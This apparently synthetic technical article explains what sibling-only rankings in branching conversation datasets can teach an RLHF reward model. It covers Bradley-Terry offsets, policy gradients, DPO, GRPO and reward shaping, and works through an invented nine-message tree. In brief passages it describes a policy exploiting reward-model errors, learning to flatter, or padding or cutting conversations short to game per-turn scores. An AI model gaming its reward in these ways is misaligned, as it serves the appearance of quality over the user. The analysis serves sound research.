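# What sibling comparisons in branching dialogues can and cannot teach a reward model

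## How branching dialogues are collected and used to train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognise than to specify, as with a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. People compare replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences by assigning each reply a numerical score, given the conversation before it. Further training then moves the language model towards replies that score well.

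Many of the conversations that people judge in this way run over several turns, and some datasets store them as trees. A conversation tree starts from one prompt and branches wherever a message has more than one reply. The message that a reply answers is its parent message, and the reply's history is everything up to and including the parent message. Assistant replies to the same parent message are siblings, and together they form a sibling group. People rank siblings against each other but almost never rank replies from different branches, turns or conversations. Yet a reward model gives a single number for any reply in any conversation, and working out how much of that number the rankings support takes some statistics.

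### The method and its vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard three-step recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to imitate example conversations with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Next, they ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt and train the reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

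During that last step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy that maximises its score without restraint ends up exploiting its errors.

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for problems with many steps, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. In a conversation, the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation. The value of a history is the expected return from that point onward if a specified policy writes the remaining replies. The advantage of a reply is the expected return after that reply minus the value of the history it answers.

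Standard RLHF needs little of this machinery because it treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. As Lambert explains, the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the reply. The return is therefore a single reward. To fit a longer conversation into this scheme, developers put its whole history in the prompt. Training then treats earlier assistant turns as fixed context, like the user's question, even if the same policy wrote them.

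### The OpenAssistant trees

The main public example of ranked conversation trees comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents 161,443 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. There are 91,829 messages in the user's role and 69,614 in the assistant's. The messages form 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of these contain only an opening prompt, waiting to be drawn in a lottery and continued. The team counts 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages in total and an average of 8.4 per tree.

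The project's website split the volunteers' work into small tasks (write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message, rank some replies) and moved many conversation trees forward one step at a time. Consecutive messages in a thread can therefore come from different people. The "user" who reports in the second turn that a suggestion failed may never have asked the question or tried the suggestion. People wrote nearly all the messages, including the assistant replies; only 8,576 are synthetic. A small number of heavy contributors produced a large share of the dataset.

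The project reported settings of at most two replies to a message, one user follow-up per assistant reply, and a target of nine messages per tree. These settings fit a tree with a prompt, two assistant replies, a follow-up to each, and two more replies to each follow-up. Kilcher and colleagues note that the settings varied during collection, so real trees depart from this shape and a sibling group can have more than two members. Still, the average of 8.4 messages suggests that this shape is a fair approximation of a typical complete tree.

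In a ranking task, a volunteer sees the conversation up to the parent message, followed by the competing replies, and drags the replies into order of preference. The page does not show the rest of the tree, including whatever the user wrote next. The volunteer can also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which is the only judgement on the page that does not depend on how a reply compares with its siblings.

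Under the project's guidelines, rankers should read every reply and consider which one best satisfies the user's request, putting factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They should mark a reply down for missing warnings, for formatting or spelling that makes it hard to read, and for padding that buries the requested information. They should rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct one and above an incorrect one. Personal beliefs and length alone should not affect the ranking. Under separate guidelines, volunteers who write replies are encouraged to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. The ranking guidelines don't cover the case where one reply asks for clarification and its sibling attempts an answer.

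Each reply needed three rankings. Because rankers can disagree, Kilcher and colleagues merge their orders using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. In the project's own illustration, two people rank three replies A > B > C and one person ranks them B > A > C. A and B each beat C by three to zero, and A beats B by two to one. The method takes these results from strongest to weakest and draws an arrow from winner to loser for each, skipping any arrow that would complete a cycle. Here, the arrows from A to C and from B to C go in first, then the one from A to B, and none completes a cycle. The method then repeatedly finds the reply that no arrow points at, adds it to the final order, and removes it, which gives A, B, C.

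The skipping rule matters only when majorities form a cycle, as when three people submit A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two replies cannot form a cycle, so the procedure ranks them by majority vote. The merged order does not record the size of each majority. In the project's illustration, B's unanimous win over C and A's narrow win over B both become a single step in rank.

Volunteers also rated messages one at a time, on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness. The full dataset contains 461,292 of these ratings. Volunteers saw each reply with the thread before it but without its siblings, so the ratings could in principle place replies from different conversations on a common scale. The project stored them for later use and trained its reward model on the rankings instead.

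### From rankings to scores, and from scores to a policy

To make a reward model, the team took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next piece of text with a layer that outputs one number. The input is a whole thread, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the number scores only the last reply. Scoring an earlier reply requires cutting the thread off after it and running the model again.

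Training works on gaps. A gap is the difference between the scores of two sibling replies. For every pair in a sibling group, the procedure takes the score of the higher-ranked reply, subtracts the score of the lower-ranked one, and computes a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of other reply)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, that value is the probability that people prefer the first reply. If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher than the other, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training then adjusts the model to raise the preferred reply's score relative to the other's.

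A group of two replies yields one pair, a group of four yields six, and a group of nine yields 36. The loss averages over all the pairs in a group, a practice the project took from InstructGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI did this because its reward model overfitted when researchers shuffled the pairs into the training data one by one. OpenAI had collected four to nine replies per prompt, and pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. Keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging their losses gives each prompt one update and stops the largest groups from dominating.

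When the model already orders a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss further, so the loss alone does not limit how large the scores can get. The OpenAssistant team could therefore add a penalty to the loss to keep the predicted scores from drifting too far. This penalty does not reflect the rankers' judgments.

To test a reward model, the team counted how often it gave the higher-ranked reply the higher score in held-out pairs of siblings with different ranks. This is a sensible check on what the model learned from the rankings, but like the rankings, it only compares siblings. A model that ordered every sibling pair correctly would get a perfect result even if it scored every reply in one conversation absurdly high and every reply in another absurdly low.

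In the final step, the fine-tuned model answered prompts that had no reply yet, and the reward model scored the answers. The team then used the scores to update the model with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can go. A further penalty discouraged departures from the original fine-tuned model. Kilcher and colleagues report benchmark scores for two assistants based on the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA, one trained with supervised fine-tuning only and one with reinforcement learning as well.

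| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Vicuna Elo (language models judge the answers) | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved scores when other models judged the answers, barely changed them on two benchmarks, and cut the programming score by a quarter. Many users told the team that the models with reinforcement learning followed instructions more closely. But the improvement fell short of the uniform and significant gains that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT.

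Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the source of the ranked replies may explain part of the difference between OpenAssistant's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI's rankers compared replies generated by its own fine-tuned model. OpenAssistant's rankers compared replies written by people, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control and spam filtering. A reward model trained on those rankings learns to tell better human writing from worse, but it is then used to score the policy's machine-generated text. The team planned to test this hypothesis by ranking its own model's output.

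The explanation is plausible. Lambert also reports that preference data works best when the ranked replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, while acknowledging that the evidence for this is thinly documented. But comparing one pair of models is not enough to isolate a cause. The mixed results are also weak evidence against sibling rankings themselves, because InstructGPT's rankers, too, compared only replies to the same prompt.

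### Continuing only the chosen reply

In an OpenAssistant tree, the conversation can continue from both siblings. In a more traditional design, which Lambert describes, people give a preference at every turn and the conversation continues only from the chosen response. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for example, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model live and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour.

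Under this design, a five-turn conversation yields five sibling pairs along a single path. The conversation never continues from a rejected reply, so the data don't show where that reply would have led, and every later history contains only chosen replies. A tree also continues from rejected replies, which adds histories that the single path would never reach. It doesn't include comparisons between those histories and the others unless annotators are asked to make them.

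The live design has a practical justification, since a person in the middle of a conversation can take it in only one direction. It also has the same person write the prompt and judge the replies. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether one person should do both, given the risk that the model learns to flatter. OpenAssistant divides the work into small tasks, which makes it easy to separate the two roles, but the follow-ups then come from people with no stake in the original problem.

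### What newer datasets compare

The multi-turn preference datasets of 2025 and 2026 mostly still compare siblings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples that NVIDIA released, with an average of 3.5 turns of context. Two different models answer the same history, and three to five annotators grade the pair on a six-step scale that runs from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other. They judge only the last assistant turn. Unlike OpenAssistant's merged ranks, the scale records how strong a preference is, but the preference is still between two siblings. The researchers also replaced the assistant turns in the histories with text from other models, so a user's follow-up may respond to a reply that is no longer there.

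*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger collection from Meta, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Again, people pick the response they prefer from several candidates for the same prompt. The paper mainly argues that such data have another limit, because people can express a preference only between the replies they are shown. If sibling replies are all alike, a reward model learns very little from the rankings, however many people contribute them. The researchers tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and examined sets of four replies from each. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of the four reflected traditional values, or none reflected an emphasis on economic and physical security. When the researchers asked one model for four replies with diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional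 reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

Developers who generate pairs automatically follow the same pattern. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes splitting a conversation with *n* assistant messages into *n* training examples, each with the full history up to that turn. A large model and a small one then supply the competing replies, which makes them sibling pairs at every turn, although they train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

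In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard this pattern as a defect. They observe that widely used preference datasets contain mostly single-turn pairs, or multi-turn pairs that differ only in the final turn, because asking people to compare two long conversations is slow and expensive. They instead have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant, writing two continuations of up to five turns from a shared opening. In one of them, the assistant receives an altered version of each user message, which leads it to answer the real message badly. Each pair provides an artificial whole-conversation comparison, meaning a preference between two finished conversations that began from the same prompt. The team added about 31,000 of these to 73,000 ordinary pairs and used the resulting reward model to choose among candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these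 conversations better than those produced with a reward model trained without the extra data. But it had also written the added pairs, so the gain may partly reflect its own biases.

The clearest exception to comparing only siblings, among datasets with human judgements, is *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), whose conversations mix text and images. Its trees grow from 15,604 opening questions, typically with one to three follow-up questions per round and two to four answers to each. Annotators take two dialogues at a time. They score every round from 0 to 3 and decide which dialogue has the better round, then score and rank the two whole conversations. Even the round comparisons can go beyond siblings, since two rounds from different dialogues need not answer the same message. Collecting the 32,459 human preference annotations took 30 full-time annotators, a second check by professional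 reviewers, and an audit of a fifth of the data by the researchers, which may partly explain why others compare only siblings.

All this concerns public data. According to Lambert, no open model released by 2026 came with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Large companies may well do things differently in private.

### A nine-message example

This invented conversation tree, which has OpenAssistant's nine-message shape, shows how little of a conversation the rankings cover. A user writes that a program crashes. Reply A is a guess at a fix, and reply B is a request for the error message. After A, the user reports that the fix failed and gets two replies, A1 and A2. After B, the user pastes the error message and gets two replies, B1 and B2.

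Suppose each reply has a true merit, a number measuring how well it serves the user when it arrives. Merits use the same scale across the whole tree, and rankers don't see them.

| Reply | Parent message | What the reply does | True merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The program crashes | Guesses at a fix | 1 |
| B | The program crashes | Asks for the error message | 0 |
| A1 | The fix failed | Makes another attempt, still without the error message | 1 |
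| A2 | The fix failed | Makes a weaker attempt | 0 |
| B1 | The pasted error message | Solves the problem well | 4 |
| B2 | The pasted error message | Solves it slightly less well | 3 |

B has a merit of 0 because a question doesn't fix anything by itself, but it draws out the information needed to write B1 and B2. Under the design that continues only the chosen reply, a ranker who judges by immediate merit prefers A, so the conversation continues from A and nobody writes B1 or B2, the two best replies in the table.

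The tree's six assistant replies make 15 possible pairs, but rankers compare only three: A with B, A1 with A2, and B1 with B2. In each of these, the better reply leads by exactly one point. Rankers don't compare the other 12 pairs, which include every pairing between the two branches after the first turn. As a result, B2 enters the training data as a loser and A1 as a winner, although B2 is better than A1 by two points.

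## What a sibling comparison fixes and what it leaves free

If enough people rank the three sibling pairs in the example tree, a reward model can learn how far apart the replies in each pair are, but it cannot learn that B2 is better than A1, however many people take part. This limit comes from the formula that links scores to preferences and from the choice of which replies people compare.

### The Bradley-Terry model

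Statisticians use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results of paired contests, such as games between teams, into ratings. In its original form, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) sets out, each item has a positive strength:

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

A team three times as strong as its opponent wins three games in four. Doubling every team's strength doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the ratios between strengths.

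A reward model's score is the logarithm of a strength. Lambert writes each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score, then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of *i*, which gives the form that appears in the training loss:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j)) = σ(score of i − score of j)

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Minimising the loss finds the scores that make the observed rankings most probable.

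Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the formula as a convenient approximation, since real rankings also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the instructions and disagreement about values. A gap measures how reliably people prefer one reply, which can differ from how much better that reply is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, and the model will record a large gap for a trivial difference. The example tree sets this problem aside by putting merits in the same units as scores, so that any one-point lead in merit wins 73 per cent of the time.

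### Why each sibling group has its own offset

Take any reward model and add a constant *c* to its scores for both replies in a pair. The gap stays the same:

(score of winner + c) − (score of loser + c) = score of winner − score of loser

The predicted probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so they stay the same too. Zhao proves this for a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select replies across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out that the constant can depend on anything the competing replies share. Siblings in a conversation tree share their entire history, so the constant can differ from one history to the next.

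Rankers compare only replies to the same parent message, so the loss never includes the difference between scores from two sibling groups. All the scores in a group can therefore move up or down by the same amount, independently of other groups, without changing how well the scores fit the data. That amount is the group's offset. If a ranker had compared B2 with A1, the loss would include the difference between their scores, and raising one group's scores without the other's would change it.

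Training still produces some offset for every group. One network computes all the scores, so changing them for one history tends to change them for others. Whether the resulting offsets mean anything is an empirical question. A penalty on large scores, like the one OpenAssistant's training code allows, also favours some offsets over others. For example, if two scores differ by 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are +0.5 and −0.5. If each score could vary freely, such a penalty would centre every sibling group on zero, however good or bad its replies were.

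### Connected comparisons

Similarly, if two sports leagues never play each other, the results can rank the teams within each league but cannot show which league is stronger. In general, we can draw a dot for each item and a line between every two items that someone has compared. Gaps add up along the lines, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3. If no chain of lines connects two items, the comparisons don't determine the gap between them.

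In 1957 L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for the model to have a finite best-fitting set of scores, unique up to one overall constant. The condition is that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If no comparison links the two groups, the model fits the data equally well at any distance between their scores. If comparisons link them but one group always wins, the fit keeps improving as the winners' scores rise, so no finite set of scores is best. *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models* (Hunter, 2004) gives simple conditions under which iterative algorithms for this family of models converge to the unique best fit.

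Conversation trees fail Ford's condition in both ways. No comparison links replies in different sibling groups, so the groups' offsets are free. And when a dataset stores one merged order per group, as OpenAssistant's does, the top reply is always ranked above its siblings, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Training produces finite gaps because it stops early, penalises large scores, or includes similar pairs from elsewhere that were ranked the other way. Saying that sibling comparisons "fix" a gap is therefore an idealisation that assumes many independent rankings of each pair, but the offsets are free even without that assumption.

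Counting shows how much remains free. Suppose a dataset has *m* sibling groups with *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ replies. Each reply has one score. A group of *k* replies has *k* − 1 independent gaps, because the remaining ones follow by addition: four replies make six pairs, but three gaps determine all six. So the comparisons fix

(k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + … + (kₘ − 1)

numbers and leave *m* offsets free. In the nine-message tree, six scores split into three fixed gaps and three free offsets. Larger groups improve the ratio, since nine siblings give eight gaps and one offset, but each group still has an offset. A reply without siblings contributes an offset and no gap at all. Joining *m* groups into one connected set takes at least *m* − 1 comparisons between replies with different parents, and even then one constant, shared by every score, stays free.

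### The example tree, scored two ways

Because every true gap in the example tree is 1, a reward model can match the preferences perfectly by giving every winner a reward of 1 and every loser a reward of 0.

| Reply | True merit | Fitted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| B2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

With either set of scores, the model correctly predicts that 73 per cent of rankers prefer the better reply in each pair. Both sets give an average loss of 0.58 per comparison, the lowest possible. They differ only by an offset of −3 on the last group.

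That offset reverses the ranking of the two conversations. The true merits add up to 2 for guessing and then guessing again (A, A1), and to 4 for asking for the error message and then solving the problem (B, B1). The fitted scores still add up to 2 for the guesses, but only to 1 for the path that solves the problem. Any offset below −2 on the last group would make the worse conversation score higher. Centring each group on zero still ranks them wrongly, with totals of 1 for the guesses and 0 for the solution.

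### Which uses of a score an offset can spoil

Whether a free offset does harm depends on how the scores are used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. A reward function is partially identifiable when several functions would have produced the same data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of those functions lead to the same result.

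Here the test is to add a constant to one sibling group's scores and check whether anything changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list several such cases, and the others follow from the algebra below.

| Use of the score | Effect of an offset on one sibling group |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several replies to one history | None |
| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same histories | Cancels |
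| Single-turn policy gradient | None on average, but adds noise |
| Best policy under a penalty for leaving the starting model | None |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | None |
| RLOO and GRPO, with all replies answering one history | None |
| Keeping the top-scoring replies across histories | Changes which replies remain |
| Accepting every reply above a fixed score | Changes which replies pass |
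| Adding up scores over a conversation | Can change which conversation looks best |

For conversations, the second row depends on whether the two policies answer the same stored histories. If they do, they receive the same offsets, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. If each policy conducts its own conversations, the histories diverge after the first reply and the offsets no longer cancel.

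#### Single-turn policy gradients

A policy-gradient algorithm samples a reply, then adjusts the policy to make that reply more probable, in proportion to its score. (A negative score makes it less probable.) Suppose every reply to one history has an extra constant *c* in its score. Writing π(y) for the probability of reply *y* and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, the average contribution of the constant is

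Σ π(y) · c · ∇log π(y) = c · Σ ∇π(y) = c · ∇(Σ π(y)) = c · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. An equal bonus for every reply cannot make them all more probable, so its contributions to the gradient average to zero.

A constant added to both siblings' scores cancels out of the average update, but not out of the update from each sample. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and training adjusts a single parameter, the log-odds of A. With scores of 1 and 0, sampling A raises the parameter by 0.2 and sampling B leaves it unchanged, for an average of 0.16. If we add 10 to both scores, sampling A raises the parameter by 2.2 and sampling B lowers it by 8. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 4.08, so estimating the average equally precisely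 would take about 2,600 times as many samples.

To reduce such noise, developers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score that a typical reply to this history would get. By the same proof, any baseline that depends only on the history leaves the average update unchanged. The simplest baseline, as Lambert explains, is the average score over a batch of prompts, which removes the offsets' common level but leaves their differences. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAssistant used, trains a second network to predict the score still to come at each point in the reply. If that network predicted every history's offset exactly, the offsets would vanish. Any prediction error acts as a leftover offset and adds noise. The network also has more to learn when offsets vary erratically from one history to the next.

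PPO can also keep a leftover offset's contributions from canceling exactly. It usually takes several steps on the same batch of replies, and it stops pushing a reply's probability once that probability has moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of the reply's estimated advantage. The offset can flip that sign, which changes which replies PPO stops pushing.

#### The penalty for leaving the starting model, and DPO

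The usual penalty in RLHF is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhao derives the policy that achieves the best trade-off between score and penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(score of y / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding *c* to every score multiplies both the numerator and *Z* by e^(c/β), so the factor cancels. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 11 and 10. This cancellation holds for one turn at a time.

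DPO uses the same equation in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

score of y = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

*Z* depends only on the history, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two siblings. DPO puts the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Zhao observes that the same invariance that leaves a reward model's offsets free makes this shortcut possible.

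Researchers sometimes treat the first term, β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), as an implicit reward and use it to score replies. Leaving out *Z* sets the offset by convention, not by evidence of how good the history's replies are. In the example tree, suppose β is 1 and the starting policy gives both siblings in each pair equal probability. After perfect training, every winner has an implicit reward of 0.38 and every loser −0.62. The two guesses add up to 0.76 and the path that solves the problem to −0.24, so the worse conversation again scores higher.

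#### RLOO and GRPO

Two newer algorithms avoid a learned baseline by sampling several replies to the same history. One of them, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the other replies from each reply's score. With two replies, this gives the gap between their scores and its negative. The offset cancels in every sample, so it adds no noise.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the offset. For two replies, the division also removes the size of the gap, which is the one number that many rankings of the pair could establish. If the gap is *g*, the scores lie *g*/2 above and below their average, and the standard deviation is also *g*/2. The results are always +1 and −1, so only the order of the replies remains. (Software that uses the other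 common formula for the standard deviation gives +0.71 and −0.71, again whatever the gap.) A pair that splits rankers almost evenly therefore has the same effect on training as a pair on which nearly everyone agrees.

Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the scores but still lose their overall scale. According to Lambert, this gives extra weight to prompts whose replies score almost alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and its results match RLOO's up to a constant factor. But Lambert notes that the extra weight, which Dr. GRPO gives up, may be useful when only one or two of many attempts at a hard problem succeed.

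#### Filtering across conversations

Developers also use reward models to choose training data, keeping the best replies from a large pool. The offsets directly affect which replies they keep. Suppose a developer keeps the top three replies in the example tree. Ranked by true merit, B1 and B2 stay, and A and A1 tie for third place. If the developer uses the fitted scores instead, A, A1 and B1 stay, and B2 is dropped even though it is the second-best reply in the tree.

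Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much this can matter in real models. They took 378 prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, each with four replies that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the replies, and the researchers kept the top 30 per cent from the whole pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of 12 separately generated replies. This changed every prompt's offset but not the order of its replies. Between 23 and 50 per cent of the selected replies changed, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. Selecting with the original scores had beaten random selection by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, so for some models the change removed most of the benefit.

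A test that compares only siblings would have shown no difference between the two sets of scores. The adjustment's effect on a finished language model is less clear. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one policy on data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by the adjusted scores. Neither policy did better, but the judge models often changed their verdicts when the answers were shown in the opposite order, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

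### Adding up scores over turns

When a reward model with free offsets scores every turn, the return includes the offset from each turn. The offset for the opening prompt does no harm, because every conversation from that prompt includes it. Later offsets can do harm, because the assistant's earlier replies help determine which histories, and therefore which offsets, come next.

The proof for a single turn relied on the constant being the same for every reply. From the first turn's point of view, the second turn's offset is not. Write c(y) for the offset of the history that follows first reply *y*. Its average contribution to the first turn's update is

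Σ π(y) · c(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ c(y) · ∇π(y)

and c(y) can no longer come out of the sum. Training pushes the policy towards first replies that lead to histories with high offsets, whether or not anything good happens there.

Suppose the policy in the example tree picks between siblings at random. The expected return is 1.5 after A and 3.5 after B under the true merits, but 1.5 after A and 0.5 after B under the fitted scores. A policy trained on the true merits would learn to ask for the error message, while one trained on the fitted scores would learn to guess. Subtracting a group average removes this problem only if all the replies in the group share a history. Replies in whole conversations from the same opening prompt share a history only at the first turn.

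#### One constant for every reply

Even if cross-branch comparisons connected the whole dataset, leaving only a single constant undetermined for all the scores, that constant would still affect returns when conversations differed in length. For example, if the guessing branch had a third guess, also with a merit of 1, its merits would total 3 over three turns, against 4 over two turns for the path that solves the problem. Adding 2 to every score would change the totals to 9 and 8, giving the guessing branch the higher return.

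A positive constant rewards the assistant for each extra turn, so a policy can gain by asking needless questions or spreading one answer over several messages. A negative constant rewards it for ending the conversation early. No number of comparisons between replies can determine the constant, because they do not establish which score counts as zero. Averaging over turns would remove the constant's effect, but it would also change the goal. A single reply with a merit of 3 would then beat the path that solves the problem, which averages 2.

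### Which changes to a reward are safe

Reinforcement learning has a theory of how to change rewards without changing the best policy. It began with reward shaping, which adds bonuses for progress to help a system learn faster. If a robot earns a bonus for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for steps away, it can keep earning bonuses by walking in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lacked a particular form, called potential-based.

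To build a potential-based bonus, assign any number Φ, called a potential, to each situation. In a conversation, the situation is the history. Whenever a reply leads from history *h* to a new history *h′*, add

γ · Φ(h′) − Φ(h)

to its reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. RLHF for language models usually sets it to 1, and a finished conversation has a potential of 0. Over a two-turn conversation, the first turn then adds Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁) and the second adds 0 − Φ(h₂). The total is −Φ(h₁), which depends only on the opening prompt. Whatever the policy gains by reaching an attractive history, it pays back on leaving. The order of any two conversations from the same prompt stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also establishes a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change can make a worse policy look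 best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

The fitted scores in the example tree show why free offsets fail this requirement. The last group has an offset of −3. For this offset to be part of a potential-based change, the history after B would need a potential of 3, and B's score would have to rise by 3 to match. Raising B to 3 would make the offset harmless, and the path that solves the problem would again add up to 4, the correct total. But B would then outscore A by 2 points, which the sibling comparison at the first turn rules out because rankers prefer A.

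In general, a set of offsets is potential-based only if the remaining offsets add up to the same total whatever the assistant says next. Offsets that depend only on the turn number, including a single constant for every reply, meet this condition if all conversations have the same length. A constant therefore becomes a problem when lengths vary. Offsets that differ freely from one history to another generally do not meet the condition.

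Skalse and colleagues refine the result for a single, known environment. Some changes that are not potential-based also preserve the best policy there, because the best option may be far enough ahead to stay best after the change. In the example tree, asking for the error message remains the best first move for any offset above −2 on the last group. But a developer would have to know how far ahead that path was, which depends on how replies in different branches compare, and the sibling rankings don't determine that.

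Comparisons of whole conversations also leave the reward partly undetermined, but in a less harmful way. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare complete sequences of events by their returns and make errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited data, such comparisons determine the rewards of everything that can happen, up to a potential-based change that doesn't affect the choice of policy. If people could also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the data would determine those rewards completely, because the empty fragment has a return of zero against which other returns can be measured. Both results depend heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, because the size of the difference between two returns is inferred from how often people make mistakes, and comparisons without any mistakes would reveal only the order of the returns.

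## What ranking several siblings adds to comparing two

Two siblings have only one difference in reward between them, but people often rank more than two. A longer ranking gives more information about its own sibling group and needs a formula that covers whole rankings, but it still doesn't show how siblings in that group compare with those in any other.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best reply, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a reply is its strength (*e* raised to the power of its score) divided by the total strength of the replies still on the list. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking. With two replies there is only one choice, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry.

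Suppose the pasted error message in the example tree gets a third reply, B3, which explains the error but doesn't fix it. The merits of B1, B2 and B3 are 4, 3 and 2, and their strengths are 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 82.1. A ranker picks B1 first with probability 54.6/82.1 = 0.665, then prefers B2 to B3 with probability 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) = 0.731. The product, 0.486, is the probability of the correct order.

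| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| B1 > B2 > B3 | 0.486 |
| B2 > B1 > B3 | 0.216 |
| B1 > B3 > B2 | 0.179 |
| B3 > B1 > B2 | 0.066 |
| B2 > B3 > B1 | 0.029 |
| B3 > B2 > B1 | 0.024 |

B1 is above B2 in three of these rankings, and the probabilities of those three rankings add up to 0.731, the Bradley-Terry value for a gap of 1. Adding B3 to the list doesn't change the probability that B1 ranks above B2.

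Subtracting 2 from all three scores divides every strength by *e*², which cancels from every fraction, so all six probabilities stay the same. A longer list therefore doesn't determine the group's offset any more than a pair does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an absolute reward scale among the advantages of listwise reward models over pairwise ones. This is wrong for the Plackett-Luce model, which the guide presents as the standard choice.

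### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Most reward models aren't trained with the Plackett-Luce formula, even when people rank whole lists. Developers split each ranking into all its pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair, as if different people had judged them separately. But if a ranker puts B1 above B2 and B2 above B3, B1 must also be above B3. If the three comparisons were independent, 13 per cent of sets would form a cycle, such as B1 above B2, B2 above B3 and B3 above B1, which no ranking can contain.

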